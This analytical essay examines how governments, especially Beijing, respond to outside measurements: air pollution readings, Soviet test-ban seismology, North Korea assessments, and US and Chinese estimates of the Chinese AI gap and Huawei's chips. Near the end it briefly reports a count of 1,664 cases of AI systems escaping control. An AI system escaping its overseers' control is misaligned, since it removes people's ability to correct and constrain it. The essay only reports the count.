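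Once the Chinese and American governments were both publishing hourly figures, anyone could compare them. Liang, Li and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, found in *PM2.5 Data Reliability, Consistency and Air Quality Assessment in Five Chinese Cities* that official Chinese readings were no lower than American ones between 2013 and 2015. *Comparison of Hourly PM2.5 Observations Between Urban and Suburban Areas in Beijing*, a study of the city's official stations, used the US embassy's readings as a reference.

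Turiel and Kaufmann looked at five cities between January 2015 and June 2017 and were less reassured. The Chinese and American readings usually agreed well. When the Chinese stations around an American monitor averaged 100 micrograms per cubic metre, the American reading was typically about 106, and a small gap is natural because the American monitors stand in dense city centres. But Turiel and Kaufmann found more hours with an unusually large gap than the roughly one in 100 that chance should have produced. These hours clustered when the air was worst, and the American reading was usually the higher one.

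They concluded that local officials were still under-reporting heavy pollution. Their method assumes that the American figures are accurate, which a Chinese official might dispute. Another possible explanation is that pollution climbs faster in city centres than elsewhere on bad days. Either way, the dispute was now about how closely the two sets of instruments agreed, rather than who may measure the air.

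Beijing accepted the measurement without endorsing the embassy. It may have done so mainly for its own reasons, since the reforms were partly meant to stop local officials from misreporting. Unlike a government accused of hiding weapons, China's leaders did not know the truth themselves, because city officials had a reason to mislead them. This does not prove that the embassy's readings caused the reforms, but the readings did make it obvious that an important number was missing.

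### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, got much closer to a rival's weapons. In July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended nuclear testing. The Reagan administration refused to halt American tests, partly arguing that nobody could verify a ban, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a news report from the following summer. NRDC set out to show that verification was possible.

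Cochran (1987) came up with the project he describes in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*. He and his colleagues proposed it in Moscow on 22 May 1986, and six days later the Soviet Academy of Sciences had its government's approval and signed. Each country would have three seismic stations around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan for the Soviet Union and in Nevada for the United States. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987), the scientists' own paper, says that Soviet and American staff would run the stations together.

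American seismologists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and the University of Nevada took turns working in pairs in Kazakhstan with colleagues from the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow. They opened the first station on 9 July and had all three running by the end of August, about 200 kilometres from the test site. The Soviet side then drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to shield better instruments from surface noise. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), these instruments would be able to detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons.

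The stations could record earthquakes, industrial blasts and American nuclear tests, but not Soviet ones. This restriction had no effect until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. From then on, a Soviet military official flew to each station a few days before each test to have the instruments shut down and sealed, and someone returned the day after. The Americans had trouble getting back to the stations to switch them on, so they were off about half the time in the first two months.

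Cochran argued that switching off the monitors for announced tests did not defeat the purpose, which was to show that monitors could catch *unannounced* tests. He had a point, because under a complete ban there would be no announced tests. NRDC was also now getting advance notice of Soviet tests, which nobody outside had received before. But a monitor that its host can seal for days provides no evidence about those days, and no treaty could safely allow that.

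The Nevada half went worse, and this time the Reagan administration was the obstacle. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American device that estimates the size of an explosion from the speed of its shock wave. The administration wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX for checking compliance with an existing treaty. Moscow refused to let the scientists attend, so they could stay only seven days and had to choose the sites from La Jolla, California, using slides, rock samples and maps. A team from the University of Nevada then began recording without them.

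The existing treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding that limit. American analysts had estimated the size of Soviet tests from pressure waves that reached distant stations. The rock deep below the Kazakh site absorbs less of these waves than the rock below Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looks bigger from far away than an American one of the same size. Analysts who corrected too little for this difference would mistake some legal tests for violations.

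The Kazakh stations could help measure the correction needed for the Soviet figures. A seismic wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does in the other direction, and the US government knew the size of its own explosions. Comparing readings of Nevada tests from the Kazakh stations with readings from well-calibrated stations elsewhere would therefore show how large the correction should be. The Soviet military had sealed the instruments during its own tests, but this comparison needed only American ones. Cochran's preliminary finding was that the data fitted Soviet compliance.

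NRDC wanted a test ban, so American officials who opposed one had some reason to discount this finding. But Cochran notes that a review by another seismologist had already undermined the accusation.

The two governments used the project very differently. Moscow was opening up a secret area and publicizing that it was doing so. The ruling Communist Party's Central Committee backed the project on the day the first station opened. Its *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986) also directed the party's propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a television story featuring the American scientists.

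In Washington, Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle publicly criticised the project, while other officials quietly encouraged it. NRDC's status report credits the project with persuading moderate members of Congress that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding for a year all but the smallest tests, but its negotiators later dropped the measure in talks with the Senate. The third station was not yet running, so the members were responding to Soviet openness rather than to anything the instruments had recorded.

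In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko argue that stalled test talks got moving because of the project's successful demonstration and the conclusion that allegations of Soviet breaches were mistaken. They may give the project too much credit, since Gorbachev was changing much else in Soviet policy at the time. But the partners valued the results enough to continue. In June 1987 they agreed on five new Soviet stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data*.

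### A seat in Vienna

While NRDC needed a Soviet partner for every station, the Open Nuclear Network (ONN), a non-governmental group in Vienna, has tried to make itself acceptable to several governments at once. Austria is neutral and hosts the IAEA, so diplomats from rival states are already there. *Open Nuclear Network*, an undated profile on nonproliferation.eu, says the group works with "professionally and culturally diverse teams" from all the relevant countries. The profile lists staff who specialise in North-East Asia, the former Soviet Union and NATO's nuclear policy, but does not give their nationalities.

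ONN's largest recent project on North Korea was more Western than ONN's location suggests. VERTIC, a research group in London, led it with RUSI, another London institute, and the James Martin Center, part of the same Middlebury Institute whose researchers found the silos near Yumen. Canada's foreign ministry funded the project. ONN is a programme of PAX sapiens, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Completes Multi-year VERTIC-led Project on Open-Source Assessments* (2026).

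ONN's partners modelled how much weapons material North Korea could make, starting from its uranium mines, and ONN worked out what kinds of arsenal that amount would allow. With VERTIC, ONN also revised estimates of uranium enrichment using photographs from North Korean state media. ONN compared North Korea's explosives-testing sites with those of five nuclear-armed states.

On 26 March 2026 the partners presented their findings in Vienna. Open Nuclear Network's *VERTIC and ONN Present Multi-Year Project Findings on the DPRK's Nuclear Programme* (2026) lists the attendees, who included diplomats from Russia, South Korea, France, Australia and three other countries, and a representative of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. It lists no one from China's or North Korea's missions.

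Russia attended even though it had used its veto two years earlier to close the UN panel that studied North Korea. Its attendance is weak evidence of acceptance, because a diplomat can attend a briefing just to find out what others know, and the findings were about North Korea, not Russia. Better evidence would be a Russian official using one of ONN's estimates, a Russian institute rerunning the model, or a detailed written objection. There is no public sign of any of these.

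### Quoting the other side's numbers

Russian and Chinese officials are more relaxed about Western estimates when the subject is American forces. In the clearest example, a reporter asked Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, about a study of US nuclear targeting by NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which supposedly suggested that the United States might aim its missiles at Russian economic facilities instead of cities. Ryabkov said he had read the report and that the Russian media had taken the point out of context. FAS noted that he then summarised it correctly. Ryabkov corrected his own country's press in favour of an American source, whereas Moscow treated Bellingcat very differently.

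In other cases, it is harder to tell whether a rival state accepted Western evidence. In January 2022 Vladimir Yermakov, a Russian foreign ministry official, demanded that the United States withdraw "about 200" B61 nuclear bombs from Europe, according to Report's *US has about 200 atomic bombs in 5 NATO non-nuclear countries*. FAS's *Publication: US Nuclear Weapons in Europe* had given an earlier estimate of 150 to 200. Yermakov may have taken his figure from Western researchers, but he named no source, and it could also have come from Russia's own spies and satellites.

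In February 2025 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that the United States spends more on defence than the next eight countries combined (China Daily, 2025). He didn't name a source. One possible source is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes yearly estimates of military spending.

Beijing's treatment of SIPRI's nuclear estimates is easier to follow. When SIPRI published its 2024 figures, Global Times (2024) quoted analysts who described talk of a Chinese nuclear threat as an American excuse, and who pointed out that the United States had nearly half of the world's warheads. In June 2026 a reporter asked the defence ministry about SIPRI's finding that China was still expanding its arsenal. The spokesman called for an end to "unfounded speculations and propaganda", according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent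 predictable* (2026), but the published account of his reply contains no number of warheads. (Chinese commentators have also made selective use of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field.)

Beijing has a reason to trust SIPRI's figures for China less. SIPRI is based in Stockholm, but it has warned that many of its assessments rely on US Defense Department data because China has never declared the size of its arsenal, and that they "must therefore be treated with caution". The defence ministry could have made this point, which would have been a better answer than calling the estimate propaganda.

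### A Chinese tracker of American aircraft

The South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a think tank at Peking University, applies the same kind of scrutiny to the United States. Its paper *US Close-in Reconnaissance over the South China Sea Increased Sharply in July* (2020) explains that SCSPI began tracking American reconnaissance flights that month because only the two countries' armed forces knew the details. SCSPI uses open sources, including the signals that aircraft broadcast to identify themselves. Its 2026 report, *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea*, counts about 1,200 reconnaissance sorties in 2025.

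SCSPI's language is often hostile, but some of its findings don't suit Beijing. According to Newsweek (2024), SCSPI said that American aircraft had "intruded" in 2023, but also that most of them stayed at least 30 nautical miles from the baselines from which China measures its territorial waters. That would put them in international airspace. In its latest report, SCSPI says that American warships passed through the Taiwan Strait three times in 2025, down from 12 in 2021.

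SCSPI's best-known claim is that an American RC-135 spy plane flying near the Chinese island of Hainan on 7 September 2020 changed its identification code mid-flight to one from Malaysia's range and seemed to be disguising itself as a Malaysian aircraft. China's foreign ministry soon accused the United States of using such disguises at least 100 times that year, according to Liu's *US spy planes posing as airliners 'serious threat' in South China Sea*.

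The part about the code was true. In The Aviationist's *Yes, U.S. RC-135s Have Used Bogus Hex Codes* (2020), a former RC-135 commander, Robert Hopkins, confirmed that the planes had been sending false codes. But he said the codes were random, would not fool any air defence radar, and were probably meant to confuse amateur flight trackers. If his guess is right, the US Air Force was changing its behaviour because of open-source analysts. Observers outside China had also recorded the practice, for example off Venezuela in 2019, so readers did not have to trust SCSPI to accept its factual claim.

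American officials said little, although the Air Force knew whether its own plane had changed its code. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the head of US air forces in the Pacific, objected to the word "spoofing", Asia Times reports, and air force officials refused to confirm the story. The South China Morning Post quotes Wilsbach as saying, "I know we follow the rules for international airspace". Like Araghchi's sentence about uranium, this addressed a different question from the one the evidence had raised.

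American critics also brought up SCSPI's ties to the Chinese state. The Aviationist points out that its advisory board includes serving Chinese military officers. Most Western think tanks are less closely linked to their armed forces, though ASPI, with its seconded officials, comes close. Adams, an air force captain giving his own views in *Truth to Power through Execution*, calls SCSPI "government-sponsored" and treats the story as information warfare, though he accepts that the code changed. He also says a later SCSPI report contained "multiple false statements" but doesn't list them, an omission Western analysts criticize when Beijing makes it.

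The two sides still clearly differ in how they treat readers. Newsweek reported SCSPI's count, and an American officer could discuss its claim in an air force publication. An American researcher could also recheck SCSPI's flight data. There is no report of Washington punishing SCSPI or anyone who cites it, whereas Russians can face prosecution for citing Bellingcat.

### Ranking the explanations

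In these cases, whether a government accepted evidence probably depended more on whether it welcomed the findings than on anything else. The seismic project is the closest to a controlled comparison. Both governments dealt with the same scientists and data, so joint staffing can't explain why they responded differently. Moscow promoted the work because it wanted to look serious about a test ban and had a chance to clear itself of an accusation of cheating. The Reagan administration obstructed the work because it wanted to continue testing.

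The state's own replication comes second, but it matters most when a finding is unwelcome. Beijing's air quality is the only case here in which a government moved towards an outsider's unwelcome measurement, and it did so by taking its own measurements. This worked because China could easily buy monitors and had a use for the results. A government that already knows the answer gains much less from replication, although researchers in its universities might still learn something.

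Joint staffing is third. It greatly affected what evidence existed, because it put American instruments near a Soviet test site, which published methods and disclosed funding could not have done. It did less to change minds. Russia's veto ended the UN's North Korea panel even though the panel had Russian and Chinese members.

Being based in a neutral country ranks last. Being in Vienna may have made it easier for Russian diplomats to attend ONN's briefing, but being in Stockholm did not protect SIPRI's estimate of China's warheads from rejection. With so few cases, the order of the last two factors could easily be wrong. A better test would be a jointly staffed project in a neutral country that found something its host governments had hoped to hide.

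## How has Beijing treated foreign measurements of Chinese AI?

By the spring of 2026, three American organisations had estimated how far the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones. Stanford University reported that the gap had "effectively closed". The research group Epoch AI put it at seven months on average, and a US government centre put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind. Chinese state media welcomed Stanford's finding, but no Chinese ministry is known to have answered the other two. Because all three organisations are American, comparing these responses helps to show whether Beijing objects to foreign analysts or to unfavourable findings.

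### How the three numbers are made

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), part of an annual series that compiles data from other sources, says the gap between top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely", but warns of growing doubts about the tests behind such comparisons. The best-known figure, a gap of 2.7% in March 2026, comes from Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) identifies the models behind the 2.7% figure as Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, and China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

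The 2.7% gap in Arena ratings is not a useful measure of how much less capable the Chinese model was, because the ratings have no natural zero. Leading models were rated roughly 1,500 at the time, so the gap was about 40 points, and a model with a 40-point lead wins about 56% of the votes. Everyday requests tend to make strong models look alike, because people have to choose on style when both answers are correct.

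Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. For each day since 2023, it calculates how much earlier American models had passed the best Chinese model's score. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released it. When Epoch's data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had yet beaten OpenAI's o3, released that April. The gap was then about eight months, slightly longer than average.

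The government centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the US Commerce Department and runs its own tests. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It combined the results with a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability:

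1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On its scale, a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus should solve about three-quarters of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. Opus had a much smaller lead over its Chinese rival on Arena. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

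### Why they differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own published results put V4 level with American models only two months old. CAISI agreed that V4 was strong at mathematics, where it beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests. But on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, while DeepSeek could choose which results to report. A Chinese critic could still object that the gaps were widest on tests that CAISI had developed itself or that are not public. There is a good reason to keep some tests private, since developers can train a model on published questions, even by accident. But a Chinese laboratory then cannot repeat the part of the evaluation that most affects the result.

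Converting scores into months is also difficult because companies release models in steps. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that an analyst can count from the American model just above the Chinese one, count from the one just below, or draw a smooth line between them. Suppose that the best American model scores 100 from January and 120 from July, and that a Chinese model scores 115 in September. The Chinese model is two months behind by the first method, eight by the second and about three and a half by the third. Epoch in effect uses the first method and averages the result over every day, while CAISI fits trend lines. Neither method is wrong, but Epoch's seven months and CAISI's eight agree less closely than they appear to.

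The estimates also go out of date quickly. In July 2026 CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable as an American model from December, which implies a lag of six months. Epoch AI has found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It compared types of model rather than countries, though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

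News reports have drawn opposite conclusions from different measurements of Chinese AI. The Decoder reported CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 under the headline *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Then, on 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked above one of Anthropic's recent flagship models on Arena, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 could be close to the lead on Arena, which ranks models by votes, and still be well behind in hacking.

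### Which numbers China's media used

*Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, called Stanford's findings "a turning point that signals the end of a long-assumed US lead". It quoted a figure of 2.7% without explaining what it was a percentage of. Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026) was more restrained and mentioned only a "narrowing" gap in performance. Both articles also reported American strengths. Cheng noted that the United States had produced 50 major models in 2025 to China's 30, and Xinhua reported that the United States had more of the higher-impact patents. So the coverage was favourable to China but not especially misleading.

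The analysis by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai used Stanford's survey as its core reference. The researchers repeated some results that were awkward for China, such as a test in which misleadingly worded questions cut the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 model from over 90% to 14.4%. They also noted that people from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sat on the survey's steering committee, but did not treat this as a problem. Anthropic made the American model in the 2.7% comparison, so a critic could easily have alleged a conflict of interest. Chinese officials have given much more attention to ASPI's ties to arms companies.

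Newspapers and a university, but no ministry, relied on a foreign analyst's numbers, which is the second level of acceptance (citing the source). The same China Daily article even quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the American lead might be as little as three to six months.

Chinese-language searches find no official reply to Epoch or CAISI, but they cover Chinese websites poorly and could have missed one. It would not be surprising if Beijing had ignored Epoch, because Epoch's estimate contains no accusations. Silence about CAISI would be harder to explain, because CAISI would be easy to criticize.

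CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, describing the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying that "American AI dominates". Lutnick also promised to ensure continued American leadership, although his own department ran the test and it was supposed to be neutral. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that a Republican congressman hoped the findings would build support for banning DeepSeek from government devices.

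CAISI's staffing and choice of subjects also show signs of political pressure. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI's new head had lost the job after four days and that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna was criticising his political opponents, but a Chinese official could cite the letter to argue that politicians influence what CAISI publishes.

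This would be a good reason to discount CAISI's conclusions, but not to ignore its data. Some of its later findings also went against its apparent interest. In 2025 it said that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July it called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time of its release. Given CAISI's instructions, the findings favorable to China should be more persuasive than its estimate of the lag, but Chinese state media seem not to have used them.

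### Accusations of copying

The Chinese government did respond in July and September 2026 to American claims that Chinese companies had copied American models. Those claims were accusations by US officials, not measurements by a tracker, so the responses are a poor guide to how Beijing treats trackers, though they show what it says when it decides to answer.

The dispute is about distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers everywhere use the technique, often on their own models. The American complaint is that Chinese companies used it secretly and on a huge scale to copy others' models. DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly copying an Anthropic model while developing Kimi K3. Anthropic had said in February that it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with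 its Claude models to Moonshot, and that hundreds of fake accounts had been used.

In July, China's Commerce Ministry said that the accusation against Moonshot lacked evidence and was "a classic case of hegemonic behavior". It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had urged the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, describes the statement as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation.

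The ministry's main factual argument was that Chinese companies release their models very soon after the leading American ones. It seems to have reasoned that this left little time for copying, but the interval would also be short if copying worked well. Anthropic had complained five months before Kimi K3 came out, which left plenty of time to train on its models' answers. The ministry's argument depended on the size of the gap between the two countries' models, but the ministry did not cite Stanford or anyone else who had measured that gap.

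The ministry also did not address the fake accounts. It said American companies had distilled Chinese models but named none of them and gave no evidence, although it criticized Washington for doing the same.

On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique and that the accusation reflected American anxiety and a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). It also threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told reporters that she had not read the reports but that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation, according to *US should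 refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (Global Times, 2026).

Chen and Li object that the advisory provided no evidence. Their objection deserves to be taken seriously, because the best evidence is probably in the American companies' records of who used their models, which outsiders can't inspect. Moonshot could help settle the matter by letting independent experts examine its training data, but that would reveal commercial secrets.

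The same Global Times article ends its attack on Washington by citing, without objection, figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to many AI models. Chen and Li report that Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row, and say this put them first globally. OpenRouter can count only the requests that pass through it, so its figures do not establish a global ranking.

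### The company that takes chips apart

Beijing's harshest known response to a foreign measurement of Chinese AI was to blacklist TechInsights, an Ottawa company that buys computer chips and takes them apart to find out who made the pieces. On 3 October 2025, TechInsights announced its findings from several samples of the Ascend 910C, one of Huawei's leading AI processors. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made the processor's dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The samples also contained memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

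This was unwelcome for at least two reasons. It suggested that China was still far from making its own AI chips, and it drew attention to parts Huawei was not supposed to be able to get. TechInsights had earlier helped reveal TSMC's dies in the older Ascend 910B, which exposed TSMC to a possible $1 billion fine, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*.

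Notebookcheck quotes TSMC as saying that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a "more recently manufactured die". TSMC thus accepted the identification but disputed any inference that it was still supplying Huawei, a kind of answer that governments seldom give.

On 9 October, six days after the announcement, China's Commerce Ministry put TechInsights and its foreign branches on its "unreliable entity list", along with 13 other organisations. They may not trade with China or make new investments there. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that nobody in China may do business or cooperate with them, "particularly the transmission of data and provision of sensitive information". Global Trade Alert, which records trade restrictions, lists no removal date for the measure.

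The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) gave three grounds for the listings: military and technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China", and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. Its statement does not mention Huawei or specify which ground applied to TechInsights, though the third fits the company best.

Many people assumed that Beijing listed TechInsights in revenge for the report on Huawei's chips, and there are decent reasons to think so. Unlike most of the others on the list, TechInsights is not a defence company. The ministry also named it in the announcement's first line, and the ban on sending data makes little sense for a drone maker. CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), an analysis by a Japanese export-control centre, notes that earlier listings had mostly restricted trade and investment, and suggests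 that Beijing had TechInsights in mind when it added the ban on data.

But it is still an inference that China listed TechInsights in revenge for its October report, and the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. TechInsights (2025) had given its first analyses of the 910C to subscribers in August, and its work on the 910B was a year old. China also greatly tightened its controls on rare earth exports on the day of the listing, so the listing may have been part of a wider trade dispute. Other organisations on the list also deal in information. Bloomberg Law's *China Adds More Foreign Entities to Unreliable Entity List* (2025) includes Recorded Future, an American company that analyses security threats, and the Halifax International Security Forum, which holds an annual conference. Beijing could have been punishing TechInsights for years of work that helped Washington enforce its export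 controls, and the October report could have been the final trigger or a coincidence.

TechInsights can still take apart any Chinese chip it obtains abroad. The ban mainly stops people in China from helping the company. Like the sanctions on Kharon, it therefore makes replication harder.

In 2023, China had already tightened overseas access to several databases that analysts relied on. The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing did this partly because American think tanks' reports had alarmed it. CSET, one of the think tanks the newspaper mentioned, learned that March of changes to its access to CNKI, a large database of Chinese academic papers. Many university libraries received the same notice, so the restrictions affected more than the think tanks that had alarmed Beijing. Such restrictions are also likely to make foreign estimates of Chinese AI less accurate, and so easier to dismiss.

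### Nationality or bad news?

The table leaves out the distillation claims, because they were not measurements.

| Finding | Producer | Welcome in Beijing? | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap "effectively closed" | Stanford, an American university | Yes | State media reported it approvingly |
| US lead of three to six months | US treasury secretary | Yes | China Daily quoted him |
| Chinese models used most | OpenRouter, an American company | Yes | Global Times quoted it |
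| Average lag of seven months | Epoch AI, an American research group | No | None found |
| DeepSeek V4 eight months behind | CAISI, a US government centre | No | None found |
| GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model | CAISI | Yes | None found |
| Foreign parts in Huawei's processor | TechInsights, a Canadian company | No | Blacklisting |

Whether a finding was welcome explains these responses much better than nationality does, because no unwelcome finding got a friendly reception. Nationality alone can't explain them, since six of the seven findings came from Americans and Chinese state media used three of them.

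CAISI's praise for GLM-5.2 is the exception, since searches found no Chinese coverage of it. If Chinese editors cared only about good news, they should have reported an American government agency's praise for a Chinese model. They may not have wanted to lend authority to an agency that had also criticized DeepSeek, in which case the source did matter. They may also have overlooked a technical web page, or the searches may have missed their articles. One case can't show which explanation is right.

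A bigger gap in the evidence is that every source in the table is Western. Testing how much nationality matters would require an unwelcome measurement from elsewhere, such as a Brazilian laboratory that also put DeepSeek eight months behind. Beijing might answer it more politely or more fully, and these cases don't rule that out. If a future edition of Stanford's AI Index reports that the American lead has grown, Beijing's response would be a partial test. Stanford's 2025 Index still found the United States dominant, and China Daily recalled that finding a year later without disputing it, but by then it only made China's progress look more impressive.

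China's sanctions over Xinjiang research suggested that Beijing punishes findings that do it practical harm, and these cases also fit that explanation. A lag of seven or eight months is mildly embarrassing, but it doesn't cause any company to lose a supplier. TechInsights' discoveries could help Washington cut Huawei off from parts it needed. CAISI's work could also hurt Chinese companies if Congress used it to ban their models, but Beijing can't blacklist a US government agency as easily as it can blacklist TechInsights, a company in Ottawa.

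## Could Beijing accept an AI tracker based in the United States or Britain?

Beijing could probably accept an American or British AI tracker as one source of facts about the industry, since Chinese state media already quote such sources when the numbers suit them. It is very unlikely to agree in advance to let a foreign tracker declare China in breach of an agreement. An AI agreement would also need someone to do less contentious jobs, such as listing large data centres. Beijing's answer would depend on the tracker and probably also on the job.

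### Three candidates

Epoch AI, the American research group which estimated that China was seven months behind, is the obvious candidate. It studies models, chips and data centres, and says that it neither lobbies nor recommends policies. It is also fairly open about its funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, after $2.74 million in March for a public tracker of data centres. Coefficient Giving's grants since 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Bellingcat, by comparison, says no single funder should provide more than 15% of its annual budget.

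A Chinese official might prefer to quote a much smaller entry, the $200,000 that Epoch received from Leopold Aschenbrenner in January 2025 for a new benchmark. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in a widely read series of essays that the United States must beat China to superintelligence. The gift is weak evidence about Epoch's data, but CGTN has singled out a smaller sum, the A$5,799 from NATO in ASPI's accounts.

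Epoch also does paid work for companies it measures, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Its government clients include Britain's technology ministry and the European Union's AI Office. Its client list includes no US government agency or Chinese company, and omits payment amounts. Epoch says it prefers work it can publish but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. Beijing could reasonably ask what those topics were. Epoch also invests part of its funds in chip and AI shares, so it has a financial interest in the industry it measures.

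Epoch's own record is the best reason for caution. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them kept private so that developers could not train on them. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record score on the test for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch later said its contract had prevented it from disclosing more until then, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness.

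OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it trained on them. Still, readers needed to know who had paid for the measurement and who could see the answers, and they did not find out for six weeks. Epoch now lists OpenAI's role and promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) would be harder for Beijing to accept. It opened in Washington in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, largely to inform policymakers about technology and security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and later worked in the White House. CSET reads and translates Chinese documents, so it may understand Chinese AI better than most trackers, but that work also led Beijing to worry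 about foreign access to its databases.

Epoch and CSET have also relied on the same grant-maker, so if both reached the same finding, a sceptical reader in Beijing would probably not count it as two independent findings.

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, is part of the technology ministry that has paid Epoch for advice. In July 2026 it tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities with CAISI, the US government centre. Beijing could therefore accurately describe it as an arm of one allied government working with another. But being official has some advantages, because Beijing is used to dealing with foreign governments and an official institute can sign a confidentiality agreement on a government's behalf.

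Private British groups may attract less suspicion. In September, the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) published an article on AI diplomacy that cites 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control, 306 of them in July, as counted by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The article also cites Stanford's count of 362 AI safety incidents in 2025, and it uses both counts as ordinary data. However, most of the best-known AI companies are American, so counts like these do not especially embarrass China.

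### What Chinese experts want

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that frontier models pose real risks but distrusts the institutions that measure them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong complains that American institutions write the standards for American products, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer assessed its own model. From Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system built on US companies' closed models "cannot be separated from the interests of those companies". FrontierMath is a good example, though Dong does not mention it.

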